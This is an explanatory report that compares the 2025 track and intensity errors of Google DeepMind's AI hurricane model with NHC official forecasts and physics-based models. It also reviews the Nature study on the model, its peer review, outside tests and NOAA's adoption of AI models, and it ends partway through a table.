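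GDMI's skill was only 4 percentage points higher than the official forecast's, although its error was 16% smaller. The gap is small because the baseline, CLIPER, is so inaccurate that any good forecast scores above 70%. Some critics have argued that NHC should use a consensus of models as its baseline instead, because CLIPER is a poor measure of how difficult a storm is to forecast. If the baseline were HCCA, a consensus with an error of 52.5 nautical miles, the official forecast would have a skill of 6% and GDMI 21%.

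NHC defends its use of CLIPER as a baseline with its own unpublished study of 1990 to 2009. In those years, CLIPER's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours. Skill therefore accounts fairly well for how difficult a season was at short range, but much less well at five days.

NHC compares models only on identical sets of forecasts, so when one model misses a forecast cycle, NHC excludes that cycle for all of them. A model that often failed to run would shrink the sample for the rest, so NHC requires models to be available at least two-thirds of the time.

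Average errors are only comparable when they cover the same forecasts. The official forecast's average 48-hour track error in the Atlantic was 53.4 nautical miles over all 148 forecasts, but 49.2 over the 135 in the model comparison, so the 13 left out must have averaged about 97. Comparing GDMI's 41.4 with the full-season 53.4 would overstate the model's advantage, because GDMI's average leaves out some of the worst cases.

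### Track errors

The tables give the average errors that Cangialosi and colleagues reported for the main forecasts. The GFS, ECMWF and HAFS-A figures are for single runs of those models, shifted to fit the current storm.

Atlantic track error, in nautical miles:

| Lead time | Official | GDMI | HCCA | GFS | ECMWF | HAFS-A | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 20.4 | 19.6 | 20.5 | 26.8 | 22.4 | 27.4 | 193 |
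| 24 h | 31.1 | 26.4 | 31.3 | 46.0 | 37.8 | 45.1 | 170 |
| 36 h | 41.9 | 34.8 | 43.2 | 64.3 | 53.0 | 60.7 | 155 |
| 48 h | 49.2 | 41.4 | 52.5 | 78.9 | 65.2 | 71.9 | 135 |
| 60 h | 62.2 | 50.8 | 66.3 | 96.7 | 83.6 | 87.2 | 117 |
| 72 h | 81.4 | 66.5 | 87.4 | 128.6 | 102.7 | 107.1 | 103 |
| 96 h | 113.9 | 111.7 | 118.4 | 221.3 | 126.2 | 145.3 | 78 |
| 120 h | 168.5 | 173.1 | 162.4 | 362.3 | 174.5 | 180.2 | 59 |

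Eastern North Pacific track error, in nautical miles:

| Lead time | Official | GDMI | HCCA | GFS | ECMWF | HAFS-A | Number of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 18.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 19.1 | 21.1 | 20.9 | 180 |
| 24 h | 27.3 | 27.5 | 26.3 | 30.0 | 35.1 | 32.7 | 157 |
| 36 h | 35.2 | 34.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 | 47.6 | 43.7 | 135 |
| 48 h | 41.1 | 38.7 | 43.2 | 54.5 | 54.0 | 57.1 | 116 |
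| 60 h | 46.7 | 42.0 | 49.7 | 66.3 | 60.2 | 71.6 | 99 |
| 72 h | 52.6 | 45.3 | 57.3 | 78.2 | 71.0 | 85.4 | 87 |
| 96 h | 77.8 | 56.7 | 81.5 | 119.0 | 99.8 | 119.6 | 66 |
| 120 h | 111.9 | 87.3 | 121.3 | 159.1 | 136.1 | 163.1 | 49 |

In the Atlantic, GDMI had smaller errors than the official forecast from 12 hours to four days ahead. Its errors were 15 to 18% smaller at one to three days, but only 2% smaller at four days. At five days, the official forecast was slightly better than GDMI, and HCCA was the best of all. GDMI's error at five days was 173.1 nautical miles, compared with 174.5 for ECMWF's model.

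The pattern was reversed in the eastern Pacific. GDMI, HCCA and the official forecast were almost equally accurate for the first day and a half. After that, GDMI was more accurate, with an error 27% smaller than the official forecast's at four days and 22% smaller at five. NHC's own track forecasts for the basin still broke accuracy records that year from 24 to 120 hours, helped a little by storms that were easier than usual to predict.

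GDMI's advantage was largest at different lead times in the two basins, so it probably reflects a few storms rather than a particular range at which the model is especially good. Averaging over all the forecasts in both basins reduces some of this effect. On that average, GDMI beat the official forecast at all eight lead times, including by 12% at 48 hours, 17% at 72, 11% at 96 and 6% at 120.

ECMWF's AI model may also have matched or beaten the official track forecasts. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) includes a chart by James Franklin and Mark DeMaria that combines the two basins. In it, the model has smaller track errors than the official forecast but shows no skill at intensity. NHC's season comparison leaves out both this model and the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, which would have been the fairest physics-based benchmark for GDMI.

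### The GFS's bad year in the Atlantic

The American GFS had an average five-day error of 362.3 nautical miles in the Atlantic, more than twice GDMI's and only 16% better than the baseline. Local 10, citing University of Miami hurricane researcher Brian McNoldy, reported in early November 2025 that this was the GFS's largest five-day error in 20 years.

Melissa explains only part of the GFS's large errors. The model's forecasts kept turning the storm out to sea too early, and its average five-day error for Melissa was about 500 miles. An analysis by NOAA's modeling center, which Local 10 published later, found that Melissa alone raised the GFS's Atlantic track errors by roughly 20 to 30% at four to seven days. Without that increase, the five-day error in NHC's figures would be about 280 to 300 nautical miles. That is still far above the 174.5 for ECMWF's model, even though ECMWF's figure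 includes Melissa.

Some people blamed the GFS's poor 2025 season on gaps in weather observations after federal budget cuts. Michael Lowry doubted this, since missing data should have hurt the other global models too, and ECMWF's was among the better ones at long range. The GFS was still the most accurate single physics-based model in NHC's eastern Pacific comparison out to 36 hours, and it had the best longer-range tracks for Humberto. TechSpot (2025) pointed to the new core that the GFS received in 2019, but that doesn't explain why 2025 was so much worse than the seasons in between. When Lowry wrote in November, NOAA had not yet diagnosed the problem.

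The GFS's errors carried over to some of the models that depend on it. HWRF had the second-largest five-day error in the Atlantic comparison, at 311.1 nautical miles. But the average of the GFS-based ensemble had an error of 192.3 nautical miles, about half that of the single GFS run.

GDMI is also an ensemble average, so press reports that it was twice as accurate as the American model compared an average of 50 forecasts with one forecast. GDMI's error was 10% smaller than the GFS ensemble average's at five days and 34% smaller at three days (66.5 versus 100.4 nautical miles). Averaging therefore explains much of GDMI's lead over the single forecast at five days, but rather less of it at three.

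### Intensity errors

Atlantic intensity error, in knots:

| Lead time | Official | GDMI | HCCA | GFS | ECMWF | HAFS-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 6.1 | 7.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| 24 h | 9.3 | 9.4 | 9.2 | 12.8 | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| 36 h | 11.7 | 11.2 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.6 | 13.9 |
| 48 h | 13.1 | 12.3 | 14.9 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 15.5 |
| 60 h | 14.1 | 13.5 | 16.7 | 23.1 | 28.1 | 16.3 |
| 72 h | 14.6 | 14.6 | 17.7 | 25.8 | 29.6 | 16.2 |
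| 96 h | 17.2 | 17.3 | 19.5 | 30.5 | 32.2 | 20.6 |
| 120 h | 20.4 | 21.9 | 21.3 | 32.2 | 35.3 | 21.8 |

Eastern North Pacific intensity error, in knots:

| Lead time | Official | GDMI | HCCA | GFS | ECMWF | HAFS-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 h | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.1 | 7.5 | 7.8 | 7.0 |
| 24 h | 7.9 | 8.6 | 7.2 | 11.4 | 12.6 | 10.6 |
| 36 h | 9.3 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 14.1 | 16.2 | 12.3 |
| 48 h | 10.3 | 11.5 | 10.6 | 15.3 | 18.6 | 12.6 |
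| 60 h | 10.1 | 12.8 | 10.8 | 16.6 | 19.9 | 13.6 |
| 72 h | 10.5 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 17.1 | 20.3 | 13.8 |
| 96 h | 14.5 | 15.9 | 14.6 | 19.3 | 24.9 | 13.1 |
| 120 h | 14.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 | 18.5 | 26.0 | 12.0 |

In the Atlantic, GDMI's average intensity error was within 1 kt of the official forecast's at every lead time except 120 hours. GDMI was slightly better from 36 to 60 hours, the two tied at 72, and the official forecast was better at the rest. Lowry's statement for Local 10 that the model beat the official intensity forecast "across most forecast periods" therefore overstates its performance. Still, despite its 28-km grid, GDMI had smaller Atlantic intensity errors than HAFS-A at every lead time except 120 hours, where the two were practically equal.

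In the eastern Pacific, the official intensity forecast and HCCA both beat GDMI at every lead time, the official forecast by up to 2.7 kt. HAFS-A was clearly the best at four and five days. Kiko probably explains much of GDMI's poor result. At three days, GDMI's average error was 2.4 kt larger than the official forecast's over 87 forecasts, which adds up to about 209 kt. For Kiko, it was 12.6 kt larger over at least 12 forecasts, which adds up to at least 151 kt. If those forecasts are all in the season's comparison, Kiko accounts for at least 70% of the difference.

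The averages also mix forecasts from before and after Google replaced the tracker on September 25. NHC doesn't give separate figures for the two periods, so the improved version probably forecast intensity better than the agency's tables show.

Rapid intensification needs its own score because a model can have a good average error and still miss most of these episodes. NHC uses the critical success index, which divides the number of correct forecasts by the sum of correct forecasts, misses and false alarms. Six correct forecasts, four misses and two false alarms would give 6/12, or 0.5. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) found that the official forecast scored higher than all the real-time guidance for the Atlantic storms that intensified rapidly in 2025. GDMI did about as well as HWRF, the model HAFS was built to replace.

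GDMI is an average, which flattens rapid rises, so the individual members were more useful for forecasting rapid intensification. DeMaria's analysis of both basins, which Local 10 also reproduces, scored the probabilities of rapid intensification from several systems. The DeepMind ensemble was the best at two to three days but performed poorly at shorter range. One reason may be that the network never directly uses the latest wind measurements, which matter most in the first hours of a forecast.

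### A hard year and two missed targets

NHC's official intensity errors in the Atlantic were larger than the 2020–2024 average at every lead time, and 41 to 50% larger from 60 hours on. Errors from the baseline, Decay-SHIFOR, rose even more at those longer lead times, by up to 90%. Decay-SHIFOR bases its forecasts on the typical behavior of past storms, and several of the 2025 hurricanes behaved very differently. According to Reinhart, Erin's winds rose by 75 kt in 24 hours, Humberto's and Melissa's by 55 kt, and Gabrielle's by 50 kt.

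Measured against that baseline, NHC's skill was 50% at three days, up from 43% in the previous five years, and 46% at five days, up from 32%. Its forecasts had larger errors than usual because the storms were harder to predict.

The center nevertheless missed both of the accuracy targets it reports under the Government Performance and Results Act, a 1993 law that requires federal agencies to set measurable goals. Both concern 48-hour forecasts in the Atlantic:

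| Measure | Target | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Track error | 52 nautical miles | 53.4 nautical miles |
| Intensity error | 10 kt | 13.7 kt |

The intensity target, an average error of 10 kt, was out of reach. With that year's baseline error of 23.1 kt, NHC would have needed a skill of 57% to meet it, more than it achieved at any lead time. Even GDMI, which had the smallest 48-hour error of all the guidance, averaged 12.3 kt on the slightly smaller sample used to compare models.

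Forecasters could have met the track target by issuing GDMI's position in each of the 135 cases in the comparison and keeping their own forecasts for the other 13. The season's average track error would then have been about 46 nautical miles. But nobody could have justified that policy at the start of the season, when the model had hardly any record of live forecasts.

### How far the averages can be trusted

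The samples are small, and they shrink with lead time because a storm has to last five days before a five-day forecast can be scored. The Atlantic comparison falls from 193 forecasts at 12 hours to 59 at 120 hours. The comparisons also leave out the early storms for which GDMI was missing, including Erick, where a better intensity forecast might have made a difference.

The 59 five-day cases provide even less evidence than that count suggests, because consecutive forecasts for one storm tend to share the same mistake. Counting one forecast a day instead of four would leave about 15 cases, from a handful of storms. NHC's tables list averages without margins of error, so readers can't tell from them which differences are larger than chance would produce.

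At five days in the Atlantic, GDMI's average error was 4.6 nautical miles larger than the official forecast's over 59 forecasts, or about 271 nautical miles in total. In NHC's report on Gabrielle, the model's average error was 53 km (28.6 nautical miles) larger than the official one over ten five-day forecasts, or about 286 nautical miles in total. If the season's sample includes those ten forecasts, Gabrielle accounts for the official forecast's entire five-day lead, and GDMI was about level with it across the other storms.

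GDMI's lead in the Atlantic from one to three days is better supported. It is based on 103 to 170 forecasts and is at least 15% at each lead time. GDMI was also ahead in the eastern Pacific from 36 hours on. One season is still a short record, and Cangialosi points out that the best model often varies from year to year, partly because the models change. But by early September 2026, GDMI was ahead of the official track forecast at most lead times for a second year, in figures that combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026).

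The official forecast was also not independent of GDMI. Forecasters looked at the model while writing it, so part of the forecast's accuracy may come from GDMI. Lowry makes this argument in Local 10, writing that a bad year for the GFS usually makes the official forecast worse, but that NHC's track errors in 2025 were below their five-year average, probably because forecasters could compare the GFS with the DeepMind model.

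That is plausible, but HCCA's results weaken the case for it. HCCA uses the GFS, but the National Hurricane Center's June 2026 list of its inputs doesn't include GDMI, so HCCA most likely didn't use GDMI in 2025 either. Still, it was almost as accurate as the official forecast out to four days and more accurate at five. A consensus aid that corrected for past errors could evidently forecast well without GDMI, even when the GFS was poor.

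Forecasters could have gained more from GDMI than they did. The midpoint between two forecast positions is never farther from the storm than the average of their errors. If one forecast is off by 60 nautical miles and another by 100, the midpoint is off by at most 80. So an even blend of GDMI and HCCA, used in every cycle, would have had an average three-day error of at most 77 nautical miles in the Atlantic, compared with 81.4 for the official forecast. By the same reasoning, the blend would have beaten the official forecast at every lead time from 12 to 72 hours.

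The forecasters had reasons not to do this mechanically. They avoid abrupt changes from one advisory to the next, and they didn't always have GDMI when they needed it. Hogsett and Santos list faster delivery among the plans for 2026, so that forecasters can use the model in every cycle. NHC hasn't published how often GDMI arrived too late in 2025.

### What the early analyses got right

Most of the news coverage of the model's success drew on two analyses that appeared before the season officially ended. Franklin shared his in late October 2025. According to Local 10, it showed that the model was the best for both track and intensity in both basins, and that it also beat the official track forecasts. He called the model "the best guidance we saw this year" on Michigan Public, but in an interview that KION carried, he warned that it was new and in some ways harder to use than the GFS or the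 European model. His analysis also showed that the model did better in some storms than in others.

NHC's final figures match Franklin's ranking for track but only partly match it for eastern Pacific intensity, where HCCA was more accurate than GDMI throughout the forecast period, and the regional HAFS models were too from 60 hours on.

*Summary of the Unusual 2025 Hurricane Season* (McNoldy, 2025) covered only the Atlantic and found that GDMI "beat or tied the NHC at all lead times" on track. GDMI also led the other models on intensity and was very competitive with the official forecast. McNoldy's five-day track errors, 165 nautical miles for DeepMind and 360 for the GFS, reached a wide audience through outlets such as heise online, in *AI beats meteorologists* (2025). The final figures are 173.1 and 362.3.

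An increase of 8 nautical miles is small, but it is at the only lead time where GDMI ended up behind. Preliminary and final scores can differ because NHC revises its best tracks after the season, and because the set of models in a comparison determines which forecasts count. McNoldy's set didn't include ECMWF's model. TechSpot noted the omission and thought ECMWF's model was unlikely to have beaten DeepMind's. That proved correct, though DeepMind's lead at five days was very small.

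### How NHC described the result

NHC was slower to credit the model publicly. In the preview of their findings, Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin wrote that "a few experimental models" had smaller track errors than NHC's forecasts at some lead times. They didn't name the DeepMind model until a later section on AI, where they called it "very useful."

Cangialosi and colleagues are more direct in the final report, writing that GDMI "slightly outperformed" the official Atlantic track forecast from 12 to 72 hours. "Slightly" fairly describes a lead of 2 to 5 percentage points in skill, the measure NHC's charts plot, but it understates the difference in miles. At one to three days, GDMI's errors were 15 to 18% smaller than the official ones, while the official errors were only 5 to 9% below their average for the previous five years. The text also omits the 96-hour forecasts, where GDMI was ahead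 by 2.2 nautical miles. For the eastern Pacific, the report says that GDMI beat the official forecast and all the consensus aids from 48 to 120 hours.

These findings are hard to reconcile with what NHC told the public a few weeks earlier. In the National Weather Service interview, Wallace Hogsett says that verification over many storms shows the official forecast to be "the most skillful and consistent, surpassing any individual model forecast." The interview had been published by February 23, 2026, when WUWF's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026) quoted it. His statement is wrong for 2025 track forecasts at most lead times in both basins. It is closer to the truth for intensity. Across the two basins combined, the official forecast matched GDMI at 36 and 48 hours and beat it at the other six lead times.

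Hogsett may have had a longer period in mind. Over 2023–2025, the official Atlantic track forecast was about as good as the best consensus aids, and the best individual model, ECMWF's, had about 5% less skill at most lead times. NHC also found that its forecasts changed less from one cycle to the next than those of the GFS, ECMWF, the British model and HCCA. Neither comparison includes GDMI, because it had no live forecasts from 2023 or 2024.

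## What the season contributed to the 2026 Nature study

*Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, by Alet and colleagues, appeared in Nature on August 6, 2026, and describes the DeepMind model and its tests. Google DeepMind says the model gains more than a day of lead time for a storm's track, intensity and wind extent, so its three-day forecasts are about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The company equates this with roughly a decade of progress. Most of the study's evidence comes from the storms of 2023 and 2024, before NHC used the model.

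### Which storms support which claim

| Claim | Storms | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| An extra day for track, intensity and wind extent | 2023–2024 | ECMWF's ensemble for track, HAFS for intensity and wind extent |
| A decade of progress | 2023–2025 | 20-year trends of ECMWF's ensemble (track) and HWRF (intensity) |
| Better probabilities from 1,000 members | 2023–2024 | 50 members of the same model |
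| More accurate consensus aids | 2023–2024 | The same aids without the model |
| Help with a live forecast | Hurricane Melissa, 2025 | No scored comparison |

The figure of a decade is an estimate from a chart of three-day forecast errors, which shows the DeepMind model's errors as about 100 km for track and 11 kt for intensity. Google compared these errors with how quickly two physics-based systems had improved. Both systems are easier to beat than NHC's official forecast, which draws on many models.

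The error tables that Cangialosi and colleagues published for 2025 allow a similar calculation for live forecasts. In the Atlantic, GDMI's average track error at 72 hours was about the same as that of ECMWF's single physics-based model at 49 hours, a gain of 23 hours. The 49-hour figure and the other values below are interpolated between lead times.

| Lead time gained by GDMI's three-day forecast, 2025 | Atlantic | Eastern North Pacific |
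|---|---|---|
| Track, against ECMWF's single model | 23 hours | 38 hours |
| Track, against the official forecast | 9 hours | 15 hours |
| Intensity, against HAFS-A | 31 hours | 20 hours |
| Intensity, against the official forecast | None | 14 hours behind |

In live use, GDMI's three-day forecasts therefore kept roughly a one-day advantage over single physics-based models. Its five-day Atlantic track forecasts, however, gained less than an hour on ECMWF's. The gain over the official forecast, which is the one people receive, was also much smaller.

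Intensity errors grow slowly after the first two days, so a small improvement in intensity forecasts can look large when expressed in hours. GDMI's 31-hour gain over HAFS-A in the Atlantic corresponds to a difference of only 1.6 kt at three days.

### How 2025 entered the study

The first manuscript, *Tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, covered only 2023 and 2024, as the published *Peer Review File* shows. Google's team added the 2025 season when revising it, although no referee had asked for this. The team wanted to strengthen the operational side of the work, which Nature's editor had highlighted, and the revised title began with "Operational."

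The 2025 results are in an appendix. They cover only the model's average forecast, not its probabilities, and only the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific. For other regions, the storm archive didn't yet have final classifications, so the team couldn't apply NHC's rule about which stages of a storm's life count.

The appendix also includes scores for the version with the old tracker. That version's tracks were similar to those of the improved version, but it better reflects what forecasters saw during Erin or Gabrielle.

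The tests on 2023 and 2024 had already imitated live conditions fairly closely. But because they were run after the fact, they couldn't show whether forecasts would reach forecasters in time, and in 2025 some arrived too late.

A rerun also lets researchers wait until the storms are over to choose what to measure. The first manuscript, for instance, scored the extent of 64-kt winds. In the revision, the team proposed using 34-kt winds, which raised the number of cases at five days from 65 to 201. The larger sample is a good reason for the change. The team told the referees that it had decided on this before seeing the results, though readers have to take its word for that.

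A live forecast is recorded before the storm happens. The forecasts Google posted in 2025 were live, but the team produced the improved tracker's results for June to September afterwards.

### Authors who also judge the model

Nine of the study's 32 authors come from outside Google. Wallace Hogsett, David Zelinsky and John Cangialosi work at NHC, and Jonathan Martinez, Mark DeMaria and Kate Musgrave work at CIRA. The others are former NHC branch chief James Franklin and UK Met Office scientists Caroline Bain and Helen Titley.

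Their expertise probably made the tests more useful to forecasters. But several of them also helped decide whether the model was good enough for NHC, and sharing the credit for it gave them some reason to want it to do well.

NHC's separate report on 2025 only partly removes this concern, because two of its four authors, Cangialosi and Martinez, also co-wrote the Nature study. The other two, Brad Reinhart and Philippe Papin, did not.

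The report is nevertheless a useful check. It follows NHC's long-standing scoring rules, and outside researchers can obtain the forecasts and storm records and repeat the calculation. It also compares GDMI with NHC's own forecasts, so the center has a reason not to exaggerate the model's success. The results are less favorable to GDMI than Google's summary, particularly for five-day Atlantic tracks and for intensity in the eastern Pacific. Brian McNoldy, who isn't an author of the study, had found much the same track errors in a preliminary analysis reported by TechSpot.

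The evidence for 2026 depends more heavily on one of the study's co-authors, Franklin. Lowry (2026) uses Franklin's figures in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* to report that the DeepMind model was again the most accurate for track.

### What the referees objected to

Five anonymous referees reviewed the manuscript twice. Referees 2 and 4 were co-reviewers, so there were three main reviews. From the start, Referee 5 recommended publication after minor revisions. Referee 1 saw potential in the work but found the manuscript poorly organized and some of its claims overstated.

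Referee 1 thought it unfair to compare an average of many forecasts with a single HAFS run. Google's team replied that they had also scored individual members in the supplement, and that the average is the natural choice when a forecaster needs one number from an ensemble. That is a good reason for forecasters to use the average, but some of the lead over HAFS still comes from averaging rather than from a better network.

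In response to Referee 5, the team checked whether the model's advantage over HAFS depended on storm strength. It found no significant relationship, so the advantage doesn't seem to come only from weak storms. The team left this analysis out of the paper.

Referee 3 objected to scoring only the cases that every model had predicted. A model that rarely predicted storms could miss many and still score well on the few it did forecast, so the referee asked for each model's hit rate. The team declined, arguing that this would penalize HAFS for storms on which nobody had run it. The team pointed instead to a separate test that estimates how much a user would save by acting on the forecasts. That test counts every recorded storm, so missed storms lower a model's score.

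An outside benchmark suggests that the referee's concern had some merit. *TCBench* (Gomez, Ganesh S. and colleagues, 2026) scored several models on the storms of 2023 without limiting the comparison to shared cases. It included a later version of the DeepMind model, WeatherNext 2 Cyclones, which had the lowest track errors at most lead times and largely outperformed the other models on intensity, but gave a usable forecast in fewer than half the cases. Only ECMWF's AIFS exceeded 50%. Gomez and colleagues included very weak systems, which they think most models struggle with, so the share of usable forecasts would probably be higher for hurricanes. One author works at CIRA.

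Referee 3 also asked for a test of whether the model could predict storm formation. The team expected the model to do much better than ECMWF's ensemble but declined to test this separately. It argued that the exact moment of formation is one of the least reliable parts of the record, and that the test on every recorded storm already covers formation indirectly. It did remove a statement that the model "handles tropical cyclogenesis" (storm formation). The lack of a separate test matters to NHC because its forecasters also have to deal with storms that haven't formed yet.

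The abstract mentioned forecasts up to 15 days ahead, but Referee 3 found little evidence for them beyond five days. The team explained that few storms last more than seven days and that HAFS forecasts only extend five and a half days. It had tested storm probabilities out to ten days and general weather forecasts out to 15. The model runs 15 days ahead, but the study doesn't show that it can forecast a storm's track that far out.

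Referee 3 wanted more discussion of the study's reliance on US intensity estimates, which are less reliable outside American waters. The team added an explanation and pointed to consistent improvements in every ocean basin in 2023 and 2024. Those improvements are reassuring, but a model trained on flawed estimates can also score well against them. The model also beat HAFS and ECMWF's ensemble at predicting the distance from a storm's center to its strongest winds, but the team left that result out of the paper because the records were sparse and uncertain.

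The referees also persuaded the team to moderate its language. In the first manuscript's conclusion, the team wrote that the model had overcome a long-standing challenge. In the revised conclusion, it wrote that the model "addresses" the challenge. Google DeepMind called the result a "historic breakthrough" in its own article on the day of publication.

### Adding the model to NHC's consensus aids

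In the study's most relevant experiment for NHC, Google's team added the model to two of the center's consensus aids, TVCN for track and IVCN for intensity. They included the average of the DeepMind ensemble as one more member of each consensus and gave each member a weight.

The new model can improve the combined forecast by offsetting the other models' errors. Suppose the existing models average 10 kt too low and the new one is 5 kt too high. If the new model gets a third of the weight, the combined forecast is only 5 kt too low.

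The intensity aid became more accurate at every lead time up to five days, and Referee 5 wrote that the model greatly improved both aids. By contrast, the AI models of 2023 had improved NHC's track consensus but not its intensity consensus.

The experiment was still a rerun, and its result depends partly on how the team set the weights. Choosing them on the same storms used for scoring would make the gain look too large. Referee 1 asked which data the team had used to set them, and the team added details to the paper.

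The *Peer Review File* doesn't mention a test with HCCA, the aid that forecasters cited most in 2025. HCCA already corrects its members' biases, so adding the model might help it less. HCCA was also the best intensity guidance in 2026 through September 6, while GDMI did about as well as the official forecast, according to Local 10. These figures, also from Franklin, combine the Atlantic with the eastern and central Pacific.

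### The release of the model

For the review, Google's team supplied the code that prepares the cyclone data and tracks the storms, but not the complete network or its trained weights (the numbers a network learns in training). Referee 3 ran the demonstration without difficulty and noted that both missing parts were important for reproducing the work. The referees could query a version of the model online but couldn't run it themselves.

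The team promised to release the rest once Nature accepted the paper. Google now provides the model code, trained weights and demonstration notebooks. The licenses let others use and adapt the material, including commercially.

The released model is much easier to run than to retrain. Training each of the four networks takes about 560 chip-days on Google's specialized AI chips, or about 2,240 in total. A 1,000-member forecast takes about 20 minutes on 256 of these chips. The smaller model with the 111-km grid can run on a single chip in a free online notebook.

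The larger ensemble is most useful to people who need to act on very small risks. If protection costs a thousandth of the damage it would prevent, it is worth buying when the probability of that damage is 0.1%, but a 50-member ensemble can't show a probability between zero and 2%. The team found that for these people, a 1,000-member forecast seven days ahead was more valuable than a 50-member forecast five days ahead.

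### Tests by other researchers

In October 2026, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues at the French institute INRIA and the insurer AXA published *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, which tested AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. They tested Google's newer method on only 53 of these, all from 2025, and scored its tracks for 41. They used the ordinary weather maps from WeatherNext 2 and found the storms with an outside tracker, so they didn't test the cyclone maps that GDMI is based on.

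For about 90% of the 41 storms, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability than ECMWF's ensemble to the places where the storm went. The outside tracker found the storm in 79% of WeatherNext 2's ensemble members, against 66% of ECMWF's. This partly answers the question about missed storms, but the researchers chose only storms that had occurred, so they couldn't count false alarms.

The winds on the weather maps were too weak, the problem that Google's separate cyclone maps are meant to solve. The relationship between wind and pressure, however, was almost as strong as in ECMWF's analyses. Referee 1 had worried that the model's forecasts might be physically inconsistent because its training scores each value separately, but they were consistent in this relationship at least.

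*AIFS-TC* (Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test of the cyclone forecasts themselves. It scores the intensity forecasts that Google posted on Weather Lab for storms around the world in 2025, including those in the oceans that the Nature study's 2025 appendix leaves out. The average error across 70 storms was 10.2 kt for lead times from 12 hours to seven days. In the Atlantic and eastern Pacific, the model and NHC's official forecast both had an average error of 10.7 kt. During rapid intensification, the model's error was 23.8 kt, compared with 20.1 kt for the official forecast, but there were too few storms to be confident of the difference.

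Allen and colleagues, of the University of Cambridge and ECMWF, mainly aimed to present a competing method. They started with ECMWF's open AI weather model, whose average intensity error was 28.9 kt, and trained a second program to correct it. This reduced the error to 10.8 kt, which isn't significantly different from the DeepMind model's 10.2 kt. An AI coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, built the second program in a few hours under one scientist's direction.

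In *TC-Next*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) also used a separate program, combining the DeepMind model's weather maps with satellite images to forecast western Pacific storms up to 24 hours ahead. Their intensity forecasts had smaller errors than the model's own cyclone forecasts at every lead time. Satellite images may help most at this short range because they show the storm's current state, which the DeepMind network receives only as a coarse analysis.

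Both results bear on Referee 1's question about why Google needed to train one network on weather and cyclones together instead of adding a separate program to a good weather model. The team answered that a separate program would have fewer than 5,000 storms to learn from. It added experiments showing that joint training was better than reading a storm's strength off the weather maps with a conventional tracker, but it didn't test a trained correction. Allen and colleagues did, using only storms from 2016 to 2024, and came close to matching Google's model. Joint training evidently isn't the only way to get accurate intensity forecasts from a coarse AI model.

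## What weather agencies said and did about adopting AI forecasts

In its 2025 agreement with Google, NHC promised only to evaluate the DeepMind model. By June 2026, NHC was including the model's forecast in three of its consensus aids, and NOAA was running its own AI weather models. NHC officials said AI would not replace forecasters, and NOAA continued to invest in physics-based models.

### GDMI joins the consensus aids

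The National Hurricane Center's model list of June 1, 2026, shows GDMI as an input to three consensus aids: TVCN for track, IVCN for intensity, and RVCN for how far a storm's winds reach. Of the seven AI weather models on the list, including NOAA's and ECMWF's, only GDMI is an input to any consensus aid.

TVCN and IVCN give each of their members equal weight. TVCN averages GDMI with five physics-based models, so GDMI counts for one-sixth when all six are available, a small share for the most accurate track model of 2025. If GDMI's track moves 60 nautical miles west and the others stay where they are, TVCN moves 10. IVCN has eight members, so GDMI counts for one-eighth. Alet and colleagues gave each member its own weight when they tested the same two aids, so NHC's versions may gain less from GDMI than theirs did. But setting weights takes a long record of live forecasts, and GDMI had only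 one season.

The list gives eleven inputs for HCCA, the aid forecasters cited most in 2025, and GDMI isn't among them. NHC doesn't explain why, but HCCA weights its members by past performance, so GDMI's short record may be the reason here too. Because HCCA doesn't include GDMI, forecasters can blend the two, as Philippe Papin did for Imelda and Melissa, without counting the DeepMind model twice, as they would if they blended GDMI with TVCN.

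### What NHC's officials said

In the National Weather Service interview of February 2026, Wallace Hogsett calls AI models "new, independent guidance" on what a storm might do. They use a different method from physics-based models, but their data is less independent. The DeepMind model was trained mostly on ECMWF's reanalysis and starts its forecasts from ECMWF's analysis, so an error in the analysis can affect both its forecasts and those of ECMWF's physics-based model.

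Hogsett says the AI models helped with Melissa, but traditional models did better in other cases. Asked whether AI will eventually replace human forecasters, he answers "a resounding 'no'." He says that new tools are arriving faster than at any time in his career, and that somebody has to know each one's weaknesses. He thinks AI could help forecasters sift the data they already have. He expects that forecasters will need a few years of seeing a model handle many different storms before they can explain more fully why it produced a particular forecast.

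In October 2026, NHC's director, Michael Brennan, gave NPR a somewhat different defense of the forecaster's job (*How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, Meszaros, 2026). He said that forecasters provide continuity from one advisory to the next and translate a hurricane forecast into hazards people can act on. Neither depends on having the smallest track error, so his argument is stronger than Hogsett's claim that the official forecast beats every individual model, which was wrong for most track forecasts in 2025. Brennan also said that the DeepMind model still needs work and that his team regularly gives Google feedback.

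### NOAA's own AI models

In a November 25 statement marking the end of the 2025 season, NOAA's administrator, Neil Jacobs, said that this was the first year NHC had incorporated AI guidance into its forecasts (Insurance Journal, 2025). He added that NHC "performed exceedingly well when it came to forecasting rapid intensification" for some of the more damaging storms, according to *NOAA chief plugs AI in forecasting as hurricane season wraps* (Cusick, 2025). The evidence that AI produced this success is thin, although the two remarks together suggest it did. NHC's official forecast scored better on rapid intensification than GDMI did, and Papin based his first rapid intensification forecast for Melissa on older guidance.

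Jacobs also acknowledged that the United States had fallen behind European forecasters, and in some cases technology companies, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As massive winter storm hits, NWS has been using new AI-powered forecasts* (2026). On December 17, 2025, NOAA put three global AI models into operation.

| Model | What it is | NOAA's early results |
|---|---|---|
| AIGFS | A single forecast, the AI counterpart of the GFS | Smaller cyclone track errors at longer lead times |
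| AIGEFS | An AI ensemble | 18 to 24 hours more skill than the physics-based GFS ensemble |
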